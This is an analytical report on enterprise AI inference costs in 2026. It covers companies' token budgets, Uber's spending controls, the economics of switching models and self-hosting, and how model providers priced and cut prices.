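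Agents made companies' inference bills much larger. By June they accounted for 64 per cent of the output tokens used by OpenAI's enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) notes that providers were also moving from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. Employers therefore began to pay directly for heavy use.

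An AI bill can be small next to salaries and still cause a crisis if nobody budgeted for it. Wang, the Bain consultant, said that large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At that rate, a company that budgeted for level spending would use up a year's money in just over five months. In her example, spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers comes to $48 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of the developers' cost at $250,000 each, but she said no general manager had planned for it.

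Some bills were out of control. UBS heard of one user who spent $35,000 in a month through Amazon's cloud, and of a company that cut its internal AI tools from five to two.

By late July, tokenmaxxing had gone out of fashion. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that the industry was realising it was "a dumb thing". He compared it to the old practice of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote.

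### Uber's budget

Uber gave its engineers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in December 2025. About four months later it had spent its whole AI tools budget for 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, writes that Uber spent its whole IT budget in three months. It is hard to believe that this was the IT budget, because Uber spent $3.4 billion on research and development in 2025.

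Uber has not disclosed the budget. 虎嗅网 estimates that the company spent about $24 million in the four months, assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. Reported costs ranged from $500 to $2,000 per engineer, so the total could have been anywhere from half to twice as much. At that rate, a full year would cost $72 million, or about 2 per cent of the research and development spending, so the bill did not threaten the company even though Uber had badly underestimated it.

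Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, with exceptions on request, according to *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026). By late August, Uber was describing a softer system in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026). Engineers have an allowance shared across tools, get alerts as they approach it, and need a manager's approval for more. They also see the running cost of each session on screen. These measures make engineers aware of costs that their employer pays.

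Uber's weekly requests to agents grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while total spending stayed roughly stable from April. Holding the model constant, Medisetty found that the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34 per cent from its peak and the cost per session fell by 52 per cent.

The 34 and 52 per cent falls came from using the same model more carefully. Uber reduced the default reasoning effort to medium and shortened any session that reached 400,000 tokens. It also stopped loading descriptions of every available tool into each session, which had added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens when an engineer had more than 100 tools installed. Open-weight models may have helped hold down the total, and The Pragmatic Engineer suggests they were probably Uber's biggest saving, but they can't explain these falls because the figures compare one model with itself.

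A longer cache also helped, because engineers often leave a session for more than five minutes. At Anthropic's rates, a one-hour cache is cheaper than a five-minute one after a single such break. Storing text for an hour and reading it back costs 2.1 times the normal input rate, while storing it for five minutes and then again after the break costs 2.5 times.

Uber did change models where it could test the results. It built a benchmark for its code-review agent from real code with known bugs and scored each model on accuracy, cost and reliability. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a review cost at most $0.30 with the open-weight models Uber tested, compared with $0.50 to $2.50 with the leading closed ones. Medisetty says switching models made the reviews more accurate and much cheaper, but doesn't name the model Uber chose.

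In this case, Uber both chose the model and paid for it. Engineers can still override many of the defaults in their own sessions. As automated agents take over more of the work, Uber can choose models for more of it centrally, and the price per task should influence more of the company's spending.

### Autumn: lower prices, continued caution

In October, *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (Kelly, 2026) reported that 89 per cent of organisations in a survey by the data-software company Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans during the year because of token costs. The headline *Enterprise AI Costs Cut Programs at 89% of Firms* (Blake, 2026) overstates this finding, because the figure includes redesigns and could therefore count a company that only moved one agent to a cheaper model.

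Average token prices had already fallen by then. IT Pro reports that one index fell from a peak above $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents on 5 September. Part of that drop probably came from cautious companies choosing cheaper models.

Many companies also doubted that AI was worth the money. In a Gartner survey of 2,002 chief information officers, only 13 per cent reported significant or transformative value from AI, according to Blake. A company that sees little benefit from an expensive model will find it easier to try a cheaper one.

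The Pragmatic Engineer reports Ramp's finding that the heaviest spenders, the top 1 per cent of businesses, cut their AI spending by 10 per cent in August. But spending per employee among a similar group had risen by 49 per cent in July, so August spending was probably still about a third higher than June's.

### Limits, cheaper tiers or new providers?

The companies in UBS's research controlled their spending mainly by limiting token use. A limit in dollars gives employees a reason to care about price, though limits don't necessarily change which model a company prefers. At the prices 赵 quotes from June, $1,500 bought 60 million output tokens from Claude Opus or 300 million from Claude Haiku. But Uber's original limit applied to each tool separately, so an engineer who ran out could switch to another tool and keep using an expensive model.

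The easiest way for a company to change models is to move to a cheaper one from the same provider, because it can keep its contract and security approvals. In June, Anthropic charged ten times as much for output from its most expensive model as from its cheapest. Uber's software now flags simple Claude Opus sessions that the cheaper Sonnet could have handled.

Companies also added providers, but in most known cases they kept their old ones. UBS described a large global bank that uses Claude and also runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own hardware. This fits the January survey, in which 81 per cent of companies were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier.

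AT&T uses open-weight models for simpler jobs, such as summarising code, and the most advanced models for writing it. The Pragmatic Engineer says the company cut its AI bill by 56 per cent with a 2 per cent loss of quality. The report it quotes from The Information makes a smaller claim, that costs fell by up to 56 per cent on some advanced tasks.

If the example company achieved the same result on all its work, it would save $33.6 million a year. Losing 2 per cent of its engineers' output would cost it $25 million, leaving a gain of $8.6 million. But a 2 per cent drop in the quality of a model's answers could reduce engineers' output by more or less than 2 per cent, depending on how easily they notice the errors. AT&T avoids much of this risk by keeping the best models for the work where errors are most expensive.

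## Does sensitivity to price fall as a company grows?

Many people in the industry assume that start-ups choose models by price and large companies by quality. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that large companies with critical tasks will pay high prices, while hobbyists and developers' automated systems "flock to cheaper models". They infer this from the popularity of both expensive and cheap models on OpenRouter, not from a comparison of customers by size.

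There seems to be no published estimate of how price elasticity changes with company size. Indirect evidence suggests that a company's sensitivity to price depends more on how many tokens it uses, and for what work, than on how many people it employs.

### When switching pays

Switching to a cheaper model pays if the saving over the planning period, less the value of any lost quality, exceeds the one-off cost of the move:

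T × V × (s − q) > F

Here T is the planning period in months, V is monthly use in millions of tokens, s is the saving per million tokens, q is the value of the quality lost per million tokens, and F is the cost of testing and migration.

Suppose a company can switch to a cheaper model that saves $2 but loses 50 cents' worth of quality per million tokens. The company plans six months ahead, because a better model will probably arrive by then. Testing and migration take one engineer about nine weeks, or $45,000 at a salary of $250,000 a year. To break even within the six months, the company needs to use 5 billion tokens a month.

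| Buyer | Tokens per month | Saving over six months, less lost quality | One-off cost | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New start-up | 1 billion | $9,000 | $45,000 | −$36,000 |
| Growing start-up | 20 billion | $180,000 | $45,000 | $135,000 |
| Minor product at a large company | 20 billion | $180,000 | $200,000 | −$20,000 |
| Main product at a large company | 500 billion | $4,500,000 | $500,000 | $4,000,000 |

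The large company's one-off costs of switching models are higher because its security and legal staff have to approve a new supplier and its main product has more prompts to rewrite. Its minor product should keep the expensive model, even though a start-up with the same token use should switch. Its main product, however, has the most to gain from switching. So a large company is less sensitive to price only if its one-off costs grow faster than its token use.

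Approval also takes time. If it takes three of the six months, the main product's saving falls by half, to $2.25 million, which still easily covers the cost.

The rule has no term for inference's share of a company's costs, because a dollar saved is worth the same to a start-up as to a large company. Yet that share is the usual reason for expecting start-ups to care more about price. A large share does draw managers' attention to the price, and a start-up that is running out of money may value a dollar now far more than a dollar next year. But it also has to pay for the migration now, so a shortage of cash favours only switches that recover their cost quickly.

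Tinder shows how volume changes a large buyer's choice of model. In January 2026 it expected to spend about $1 million a year on AI, and by July the figure was $10 million, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. At the higher figure, the same percentage saving was worth ten times as much. Tinder has since moved some ordinary users' requests to open-weight models.

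AT&T now processes about 45 billion tokens a day, so a price difference of ten cents per million tokens adds up to about $1.6 million a year. It runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and plans to reach 70 per cent within a year. Its chief data officer, Andy Markus, told the newspaper that cost is a key factor at this volume.

### The cost of testing

Even a move between hosts of the same model needs testing. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that speed, maximum prompt length, compatibility and error handling varied materially between hosts. An executive at the software company SmartBear described an extensive experiment to Kulp (2026) in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. SmartBear will start sending prompts to an open-weight model only if the results justify it.

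Large companies can spread this cost over repeated evaluations as well as over more tokens, because a company with its own evaluation team can reuse one set of tests for every new model. If a second evaluation costs $10,000 instead of $45,000, the break-even volume in the example falls from 5 billion tokens a month to about 1.1 billion. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* makes a similar point about new technology in general: small firms have less capital and expertise, and large ones can absorb the cost of integration more easily.

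### Discounts and commitments

Large buyers often pay less than the list price, so they save less by leaving a supplier. Most contracts are secret, but Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate with software suppliers, has published typical terms for OpenAI. The bands for small and medium-sized buyers come from its *Why Benchmarking OpenAI Enterprise Pricing Matters*, and the others come from its account of deals in 2024 and 2025.

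| Purchase | Typical discount |
|---|---|
| Under $50,000 a year | None |
| $50,000–$250,000 a year, with a commitment | 5–10% |
| Committed API spending in general | 10–20% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, listed at $60 per user per month | 15–40% |

The 40 per cent discount required a three-year term and more than 10,000 users. Redress Compliance says volume tiers for API spending start at $1 million a year. These figures are only a rough guide, because the consultancy profits when companies think they could get a better deal, and it lists a price for GPT-4o well below what OpenAI charged.

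Discounts of this size can't make up the price difference with a much cheaper model. If a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an open-weight one costs $2, a 20 per cent discount on the closed model narrows the difference from $8 to $6. A start-up with free credits may get a better deal than a company with this discount.

The conditions attached to a discount can matter more than its size. Holmes and Muppidi report in *OpenAI Starts Selling ChatGPT at a Discount, Hurting Microsoft* that OpenAI began discounting ChatGPT subscriptions for companies that agreed to spend money on its other AI products. Suppose a company buys ChatGPT for 10,000 employees at $60 a month each, or $7.2 million a year, and gets 15 per cent off because it also commits to $1 million of API use. If it moved the API work to another provider, it would lose a discount worth $1.08 million, so it would spend $80,000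 more overall even if the other provider's model were free.

A spending commitment also changes the effective price of the next token. A company that has promised to spend $1 million and has used half of it still owes the other $500,000, so switching to a cheaper supplier saves nothing until the commitment runs out. The same is true of reserved capacity, where a customer pays a fixed sum to use part of a provider's hardware, until the customer is using all of that part.

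Cloud contracts have the same effect on companies with no commitment to an AI provider. Redress Compliance's *Why OpenAI Negotiations Are Different* explains that OpenAI use on Azure can count towards what a company has already promised to spend with Microsoft. If the company would otherwise fall short of that commitment, those tokens cost it nothing extra. The commitment ties the company to a cloud more than to a model, because the large clouds also sell cheap open-weight models.

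Small customers can also tie themselves to a provider by prepaying. Credits bought on ChatGPT's Business plan expire after 12 months, while expiry dates for larger customers' credits depend on their contracts, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise and Team plan*.

However, commitments may not bind most spending. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, its customers can leave at any time. Where commitments do bind, a large company may ignore prices for a year and then negotiate hard at renewal. Researchers who studied it for only a few weeks would wrongly conclude that it didn't care about price.

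Strict approval rules don't always favour expensive models either. Redress Compliance says that banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations often have to buy OpenAI's models through Azure, because buying directly doesn't meet their requirements. But Kulp reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere. Companies can run these models themselves and keep their data in-house.

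### When to run your own model

A buyer with enough work can rent or buy hardware and run an open-weight model itself. This replaces a price per token with a fixed monthly cost, so it pays only above a certain volume:

break-even volume = fixed cost ÷ (hosted price − running cost)

With fixed costs of $35,000 a month, a hosted price of $1.00 per million tokens and a running cost of $0.10, the threshold is 35,000 ÷ 0.90, or about 39 billion tokens a month.

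For $35,000, a company can rent two servers for a month at $24 an hour each, with nothing left for staff. If each can produce 10,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier batching example, the pair can produce about 52.6 billion tokens a month. They would have to be busy 74 per cent of the time, day and night, to match the hosted price.

| Share of capacity used | Tokens per month | Cost per million tokens |
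|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6 billion | $0.77 |
| 74% | 38.9 billion | $1.00 |
| 50% | 26.3 billion | $1.43 |
| 25% | 13.1 billion | $2.76 |
| 10% | 5.3 billion | $6.76 |

Few products have demand that steady. Activant Capital's investor report *Inference Platforms* (2026) describes inference demand as fluctuating wildly with user activity, which leaves expensive hardware idle between peaks. A host has the same problem, but when one customer's demand drops, it can use the hardware to serve another.

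Growth alone doesn't solve this problem. A company with ten times the traffic needs about ten times the servers, and if those servers are busy only half the time, each million tokens still costs $1.43. Size helps if the company has several products whose traffic peaks at different hours, or batch work to run overnight. It also spreads the salaries of the people who run the system over more tokens.

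A fall in hosted prices raises the threshold quickly. At 50 cents per million tokens, the company would need 87.5 billion a month, more than the two servers can produce.

Whether usage exceeds the threshold also depends little on headcount. The start-up with 10,000 subscribers in the earlier margin example uses 175 billion tokens a month, more than four times the threshold, while the large company's minor product uses about half the threshold.

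Card and invoice data show that few companies rent AI infrastructure. Ramp's *Inside the rapidly growing, and surprisingly narrow, AI infrastructure market* (2026) counted about 1,900 customers of hosts, routers and companies that rent out AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. These customers spent an average of $142,000 each that quarter, while the 21,500 businesses that paid model providers directly spent an average of $20,000. Some of the infrastructure spending was for work unrelated to language models, and the data exclude chips rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

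### Large firms use more AI

Official statistics show that larger firms are clearly more likely to use AI, which is a separate question from how sensitive they are to price. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, based on a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. Weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32 per cent. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60 per cent.

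Ramp's payment data show a similar but weaker link with company size. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that small businesses lag behind medium-sized and large ones in AI use, but that "industry matters much more than size".

Headline AI adoption figures depend heavily on who is sampled. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's rate of 55.9 per cent in September with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

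Larger firms also spend more on AI, according to *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives published by the Atlanta Fed. Firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, though more than half expected to spend no more than $200. Spending was also higher in knowledge-intensive industries, with $3,470 per employee in professional and business services compared with less than $900 in manufacturing. These totals include hardware, training and technical support as well as subscriptions.

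None of this shows which firms would switch models to save money. Small firms could be slower to adopt AI because of its price, but the median business on Ramp spends only about $16 per employee a month on AI. Lack of time and expertise is a more likely obstacle for most small firms.

### Who buys cheap models

Businesses that pay for access to a choice of models appear to be heavy users of AI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looked at businesses that pay for platforms offering many models, including open-weight ones. In June 2026 they spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, 23 times the $10.59 at the median AI-buying business. Of these platform users, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

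The switching rule can explain this pattern. A company with 50 employees that spends $10.59 a month on each would save less than $3,200 over six months even if its new model were free. At $248 each, it would spend $74,400 over six months, enough to make a nine-week migration worth considering. Ramp suggests that cheap models may let these firms do more with AI. Spending per employee doesn't show how large a company is, though, since a five-person start-up and a bank could have the same figure.

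A company's experience with buying AI may also matter. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that first-time buyers still choose the American model companies, while advanced spenders increasingly pay for open-source models too. Even businesses that buy tokens directly, a sample that leans towards technology companies, weren't willing to pay any price for quality. In its first month, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens they bought from Anthropic.

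About one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's AI Gateway ran at least one open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. That is twice the share that Ramp found among businesses that buy AI. But Vercel's customers build software on models, unlike most of Ramp's, so the kind of work may explain the difference better than company size.

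Start-ups such as Lindy and very large companies such as AT&T have both moved work to cheaper models, so individual cases can support either answer. The consulting firm PwC told Kulp that its clients were very interested in open-weight models but that it hadn't seen those models used at scale.

The surveys by Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz don't settle the matter, because one mixed start-ups with larger companies and the other left start-ups out.

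### OpenRouter and Azure

OpenRouter and Azure seem like a natural comparison between small and large buyers. OpenRouter's accounts tend to be small. About 700 businesses on Ramp paid it an average of $6,000 each in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, a customer would spend $24,000 a year, well below the level at which Redress Compliance expects any discount from OpenAI.

Demirer and colleagues found that demand was not concentrated in the most capable models on either platform. If large companies chose by quality, as is commonly claimed, Azure's customers should mostly use the best models. The finding is only weak evidence against that claim because Azure's customers had far fewer models to choose from.

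Azure and OpenRouter differ in more than the size of their customers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. Azure's customers already use Microsoft's cloud and may have money committed to it, whereas OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily. The Azure records also cover mostly OpenAI's models, so they contain little of the price variation needed to estimate elasticity.

In a summary of a November 2025 talk on the same research, Demirer and colleagues say that adoption speed differs substantially between firms of different sizes, but they give no figures. Adoption speed also doesn't show how a company responds to price, since a company may adopt a new model quickly because it is better.

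### How to measure the effect of size

To measure the effect, a researcher would need records of many companies' token use by model, the prices they actually paid, and their size. A simple version of the analysis is:

ln(tokens) = β × ln(price) + γ × ln(price) × ln(employees) + controls

The controls would compare each company's use of a model with its own earlier use, and account for changes that affect all companies. A positive γ would mean that larger companies respond less to price. If β were −1.6 and γ were 0.1, for example, the elasticity would be about 1.4 for a company with ten employees and 0.7 for one with 10,000. Adding similar terms for total token use, funding and type of task would show whether headcount still mattered after accounting for these factors.

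Measuring a company's sensitivity to price requires the price in its contract. Suppose a provider raises its list price by 50 per cent, but a bank has a fixed rate for another year. The bank keeps using the model because the price it pays hasn't changed. An analysis based on list prices would count this as complete indifference to the increase.

Much of the data already exists. Azure's records show each firm's daily use of each model. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says users can filter Ramp's AI index by business size, sector and funding background, and Ramp's token-management product records daily use. A researcher with permission to combine such records could compare how small and large companies responded to OpenAI's July 2026 price cuts. The study should cover at least a year to include contract renewals.

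An experiment would be more convincing. A provider could choose customers at random within each size group, offer them a 20 per cent discount for six months, and compare their use with that of similar customers paying the normal price. This would measure how readily companies of each size shift work to that provider, although six months may be too short for them to redesign their products.

### Tasks and funding

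Whether switching to a cheaper model saves money can depend on the type of task, whatever the company's size. Suppose a customer-support request uses 10,000 tokens, the cheaper model fails on one more request in every 100, and each failure costs 50 cents. A million tokens covers 100 requests, so the extra failures cost 50 cents per million tokens. If the cheaper model saves $2 per million tokens, any company with enough volume should switch.

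Now suppose the task is reviewing a contract, which uses 50,000 tokens, and a failure costs $100. A million tokens covers 20 contracts. If the cheaper model fails on one more contract in every 100, the extra failures cost an average of $20 per million tokens, ten times what the model saves. The loss grows with volume, so a two-person legal start-up and a bank are both better off keeping the expensive model.

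A large company may find better models worth paying for in only a small part of its work. Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, considers today's leading models good enough for about 90 per cent of the company's tasks.

The mix of tasks is also changing. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that customer-support teams accounted for 13.3 per cent of classified AI spending in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June, while engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent. Kharazian considers support work a good candidate for cheaper and faster models. If so, companies could become more sensitive to price even if their size stays the same.

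Funding may also matter more than headcount. According to Kharazian, 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The top 1 per cent by AI spending have a median bill of $10,200 per employee a month. A company of the same size without outside funding would have to cover such a bill from its sales. Ramp's customers may include more start-ups than the economy as a whole, which would exaggerate this pattern. Even so, such heavy spending by venture-backed companies is hard to reconcile with the idea that start-ups buy the cheap models and leave the expensive ones to large companies.

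## How do model providers respond to pressure on price?

Buyers' preference for cheap models matters most if providers respond by making more of them. Providers did so in the second half of 2026, but they also introduced more expensive models. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in July, the largest cost five times as much per output token as the smallest. By December, the most expensive of OpenAI's newest models cost 80 times as much as the cheapest.

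### Pricing for buyers with different needs

In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) work out how a profit-maximising seller should price tokens when it doesn't know how much each customer values them. In their model, a buyer has many tasks. Using more tokens on a task improves the result, but each extra token helps less than the last.

Every buyer has a different list of tasks, which would normally make the problem intractable. But with a standard formula for diminishing returns (the Cobb-Douglas function), one number, θ, captures everything the seller needs to know about a buyer's demand. If all of a buyer's tasks are equally valuable, it is:

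θ = w × s^(1 − α − β)

Here w is the value of each task, s is the number of tasks as a share of the largest possible number, and α and β measure how quickly input and output tokens improve the result. Suppose α and β are both 0.25. A support company with the maximum number of tasks, worth $3 each, has a θ of 3. A law firm with a quarter as many tasks, worth $6 each, also has a θ of 3. At efficient prices, the law firm uses four times as many tokens per task, but both companies buy the same total number of tokens, so the seller can offer them the same contract.

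The seller offers a menu of plans that combine a fixed fee with charges for tokens, and buyers reveal their demand by choosing one. In a revised version of the paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), the best plans are prepaid budgets that buyers spend on different kinds of token, each priced at cost. For example, if a million tokens cost $1 to produce, the seller might charge $60 for 20 million and $200 for 100 million. The heavy user pays more in total but $2 per million instead of $3.

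To stop heavy users from choosing the small plan, the seller has to make it less attractive, even though this also hurts light users. With two types of buyer, a seller that can't capture the full value of both should supply the low type as if each task were worth:

w_L − (f_H ÷ f_L) × (w_H − w_L)

where w_L and w_H are the values of the task to the low and high types, and f_L and f_H are their shares of all buyers. If the values are $4 and $5 and the types are equally common, the seller treats the low type's task as worth $3. If the high type is four times as common, the figure is zero and the seller doesn't serve the low type at all. A monopolist may therefore neglect its low-value buyers before any competitor arrives.

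In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *How should AI be priced?* (2026), Smolin says the theory predicts that when a cheap open-weight model enters the market, the closed provider loses low-value buyers, keeps high-value buyers, and cuts its prices for those in between.

Suppose the open-weight model costs $1 per million tokens, the closed one costs $8, and three buyers need a million tokens each. The closed model's better answers are worth an extra $1 to the first buyer, $4 to the second and $20 to the third. Only the third will pay the $7 difference. If a million tokens cost the closed model's provider $2 to produce, it earns $6. Cutting the price to $4 would win back the second buyer, but the provider would then earn only $2 from each buyer, or $4 in total. It could earn $8 by keeping its model at $8 and selling the second buyer a weaker one for $4, as long as the third buyer didn't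 switch to the weaker model.

The theory leaves out a lot. The 2025 version has one seller and one period, so the seller has no rivals and can't cut prices now to win customers whom it will charge more later. The revision adds open-weight competitors but still has a single closed provider. The 2025 version also treats the cost of a token as constant, when it depends heavily on how busy the hardware is. The theory assumes buyers know what each task is worth to them, but many companies don't.

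Smolin argues that providers charge developers a flat rate per token because they care more about growth than short-term profit. But competition could also produce flat rates. Large customers often negotiate discounts in return for a spending commitment, and those contracts resemble the theory's optimal plans more closely than public price lists do.

### Deep cuts at the bottom

The table compares each model's output price in mid-2026, or at launch if it launched later, with the output price of its latest successor. Willison (2026) recorded the launch prices of GPT-5.6, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives the price of Claude Opus 5.

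| Earlier model | Output, per million tokens | Latest successor | Output, per million tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | −92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | −90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $15 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $5 | −67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | −67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | −20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | −20% |
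| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | −20% |

The smallest models had the deepest price cuts. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction that providers let low-value buyers go, because θ depends on the number of tasks as well as their value. A company with a huge number of simple requests, such as AT&T with its 45 billion tokens a day, can be a very valuable customer. Testing the theory properly would require a provider's customer records, because its predictions are about types of buyer and price lists only show prices by model.

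OpenAI raised its top-end prices before it cut them. Sol was its best model in July. Astra took that position in September and cost 2.5 times as much as Sol did by then, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Expensive flagships may have created demand for cheaper models. The developer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that before Fable it felt silly to spend much time improving the software around a model, because a better model would soon arrive at the same price or less. Fable was so expensive that developers began to think about which work needed it.

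### Introductory prices and free credits

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October at $2 for input and $10 for output, the same prices as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and announced that both would double on 1 December. Willison reports that running Artificial Analysis's benchmarks cost $2,407 with Argon at the introductory price, compared with $5,324 for GPT-6 Astra. At the doubled price, the same run would cost $4,814, which removes most of Argon's price advantage over Astra.

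An introductory price can still win lasting customers because switching takes work. A developer who spent $1,000 a month on Argon in November will pay $2,000 for the same use in December. If moving to an equally good model at the old price would take $10,000 worth of work, the developer would need ten months of saving $1,000 to recover that cost, and many developers would stay. Google's advance notice makes the increase less likely to catch developers off guard, since careful ones could budget for the full price from the start.

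OpenAI temporarily halved Sol's price for OpenRouter customers on 17 August, and by 9 September it had cut the list price from $30 to $20 per million output tokens. It may have used the promotion to test demand before the permanent cut.

Some providers also give subscribers API credits worth as much as their subscription. In October, Anthropic and then OpenAI began doing this for people who pay $100, $200 or $500 a month, according to Willison. A developer on OpenAI's $200 plan can therefore get 20 million output tokens a month from GPT-6.2 Sol at no extra cost. If a project is small enough for the credits to cover it, the developer would save nothing by switching to a rival model, even a much cheaper one.

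Some price changes don't show up in the headline price. SpaceX's AI business kept Grok 4.6 at the same $2 and $6 as Grok 4.5 but raised the price of cached input from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens. For an agent that reads 100,000 cached tokens at each step, this raises the cost of reading them from 3 to 5 cents per step.

### Lower costs, market share or open-weight competition?

A provider may cut a model's price because the model has become cheaper to run, because the provider wants more market share, or because an open-weight model has become a good substitute. OpenAI attributed its July cuts to lower costs, but its published savings account for only part of the 80 per cent cut to GPT-5.6 Luna. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, emphasised demand, writing that the new prices "expand the range of work that becomes practical", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of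 GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*.

OpenAI did not raise subscribers' usage quotas or lower their fees at the same time, although lower running costs would have allowed either. It seems to have passed on savings mainly where customers compare prices per token, which suggests that competition influenced the decision.

Much of that competition came from other closed models. VentureBeat's *AI price wars* reports that the July cuts came days after Anthropic launched Opus 5 at its predecessor's price and Google launched two low-cost models. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot had all released cheap, competitive models within eight days earlier that month, and that only Moonshot planned to release its model's weights. Willison noted that the cut made Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic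 in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) instead describes the price war as an effort to keep customers who were moving to Chinese models.

Open-weight models can also push down other providers' prices without winning many customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have set the standard for Chinese providers since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to DeepSeek. Customers who can credibly threaten to switch can get lower prices from their current provider. Open-weight models' market share may therefore understate their influence on prices.

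Better evidence could separate the three explanations, because they predict different patterns.

| Reason for the cut | Effect on the provider's margin | Models most likely to become cheaper | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Little change | Those that share the improved software or hardware | After the improvement, whatever rivals do |
| A bid for market share | Falls | Those whose customers switch easily | Around product launches |
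| Open-weight competition | Falls | Those with a close open-weight substitute | Soon after a strong open-weight release |

The most useful figures would be the provider's cost per token for each model before and after the cut, because price data alone can mislead. Du, for instance, attributes almost all of the long fall in the prices of cheap and mid-priced models to better software and model design, and almost none of it to cheaper hardware. But the software figure is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs do not explain, so it would also include any price cuts that came from providers accepting thinner margins.

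Researchers could use the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to separate the effect of open weights from the effect of a good, cheap new model. Moonshot began selling access on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Until the weights were released, no other host could undercut it. If rivals responded to the launch, they would probably have responded the same way to any good, cheap model. A response to the release of the weights would suggest that the prospect of many competing hosts mattered.

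Anthropic cut the price of its flagship by 20 per cent within about a week of the promised release date, and OpenAI matched it a week later. But both companies made the cut when they launched a new model, so the timing may be a coincidence. Kimi also may not have been a close substitute for the flagships. It was three points behind the best model on an older version of Artificial Analysis's overall index, but 12 points behind on a new version, which relies more on private tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

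### Building cheaper models

Distillation is a common way to build a small model that keeps much of a larger one's ability. The developer has the large model answer many prompts, then trains the small model to produce similar answers. The small model tends to do best on requests that resemble those prompts and may fail on unusual ones that the large model could handle.

Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens to run and a small one costs $0.20. Using the large model to generate 10 billion tokens of training examples for the small one costs $100,000. The small model saves $9.80 per million tokens, so, excluding the cost of training, it breaks even after about 10.2 billion tokens. AT&T alone uses more than four times that many in a day. A provider with many customers can therefore recover the cost of a specialised small model very quickly.

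Providers can also train a model to use fewer tokens for the same task. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.6 to get more useful work from every token (Willison, 2026, *GPT-5.6*). OpenAI itself reported that Sol at medium effort beat Claude Fable 5 by 11.4 points on a benchmark of long professional tasks, at about a quarter of the estimated cost. Artificial Analysis found something similar for GPT-6 Astra, which matched Claude Fable 5.1's overall score at about 40 per cent of the cost per task. Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same headline prices, so most of the difference must have come from how many tokens they used and how much they read from the cache.

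An agent's costs fall the most when it needs fewer steps. Artificial Analysis found that, on a test of long office tasks, Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, compared with about 103 for Claude Opus 5, and used about a quarter as many input tokens. Halving the number of turns should cut input tokens to roughly a quarter, because an agent resends its growing history at every turn.

Small models with identical list prices also compete on cost per task. In Artificial Analysis results that Willison reproduces, Meta's Muse Ember scored about 36 at 14 cents per task, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored about 34.5 at 25 cents.

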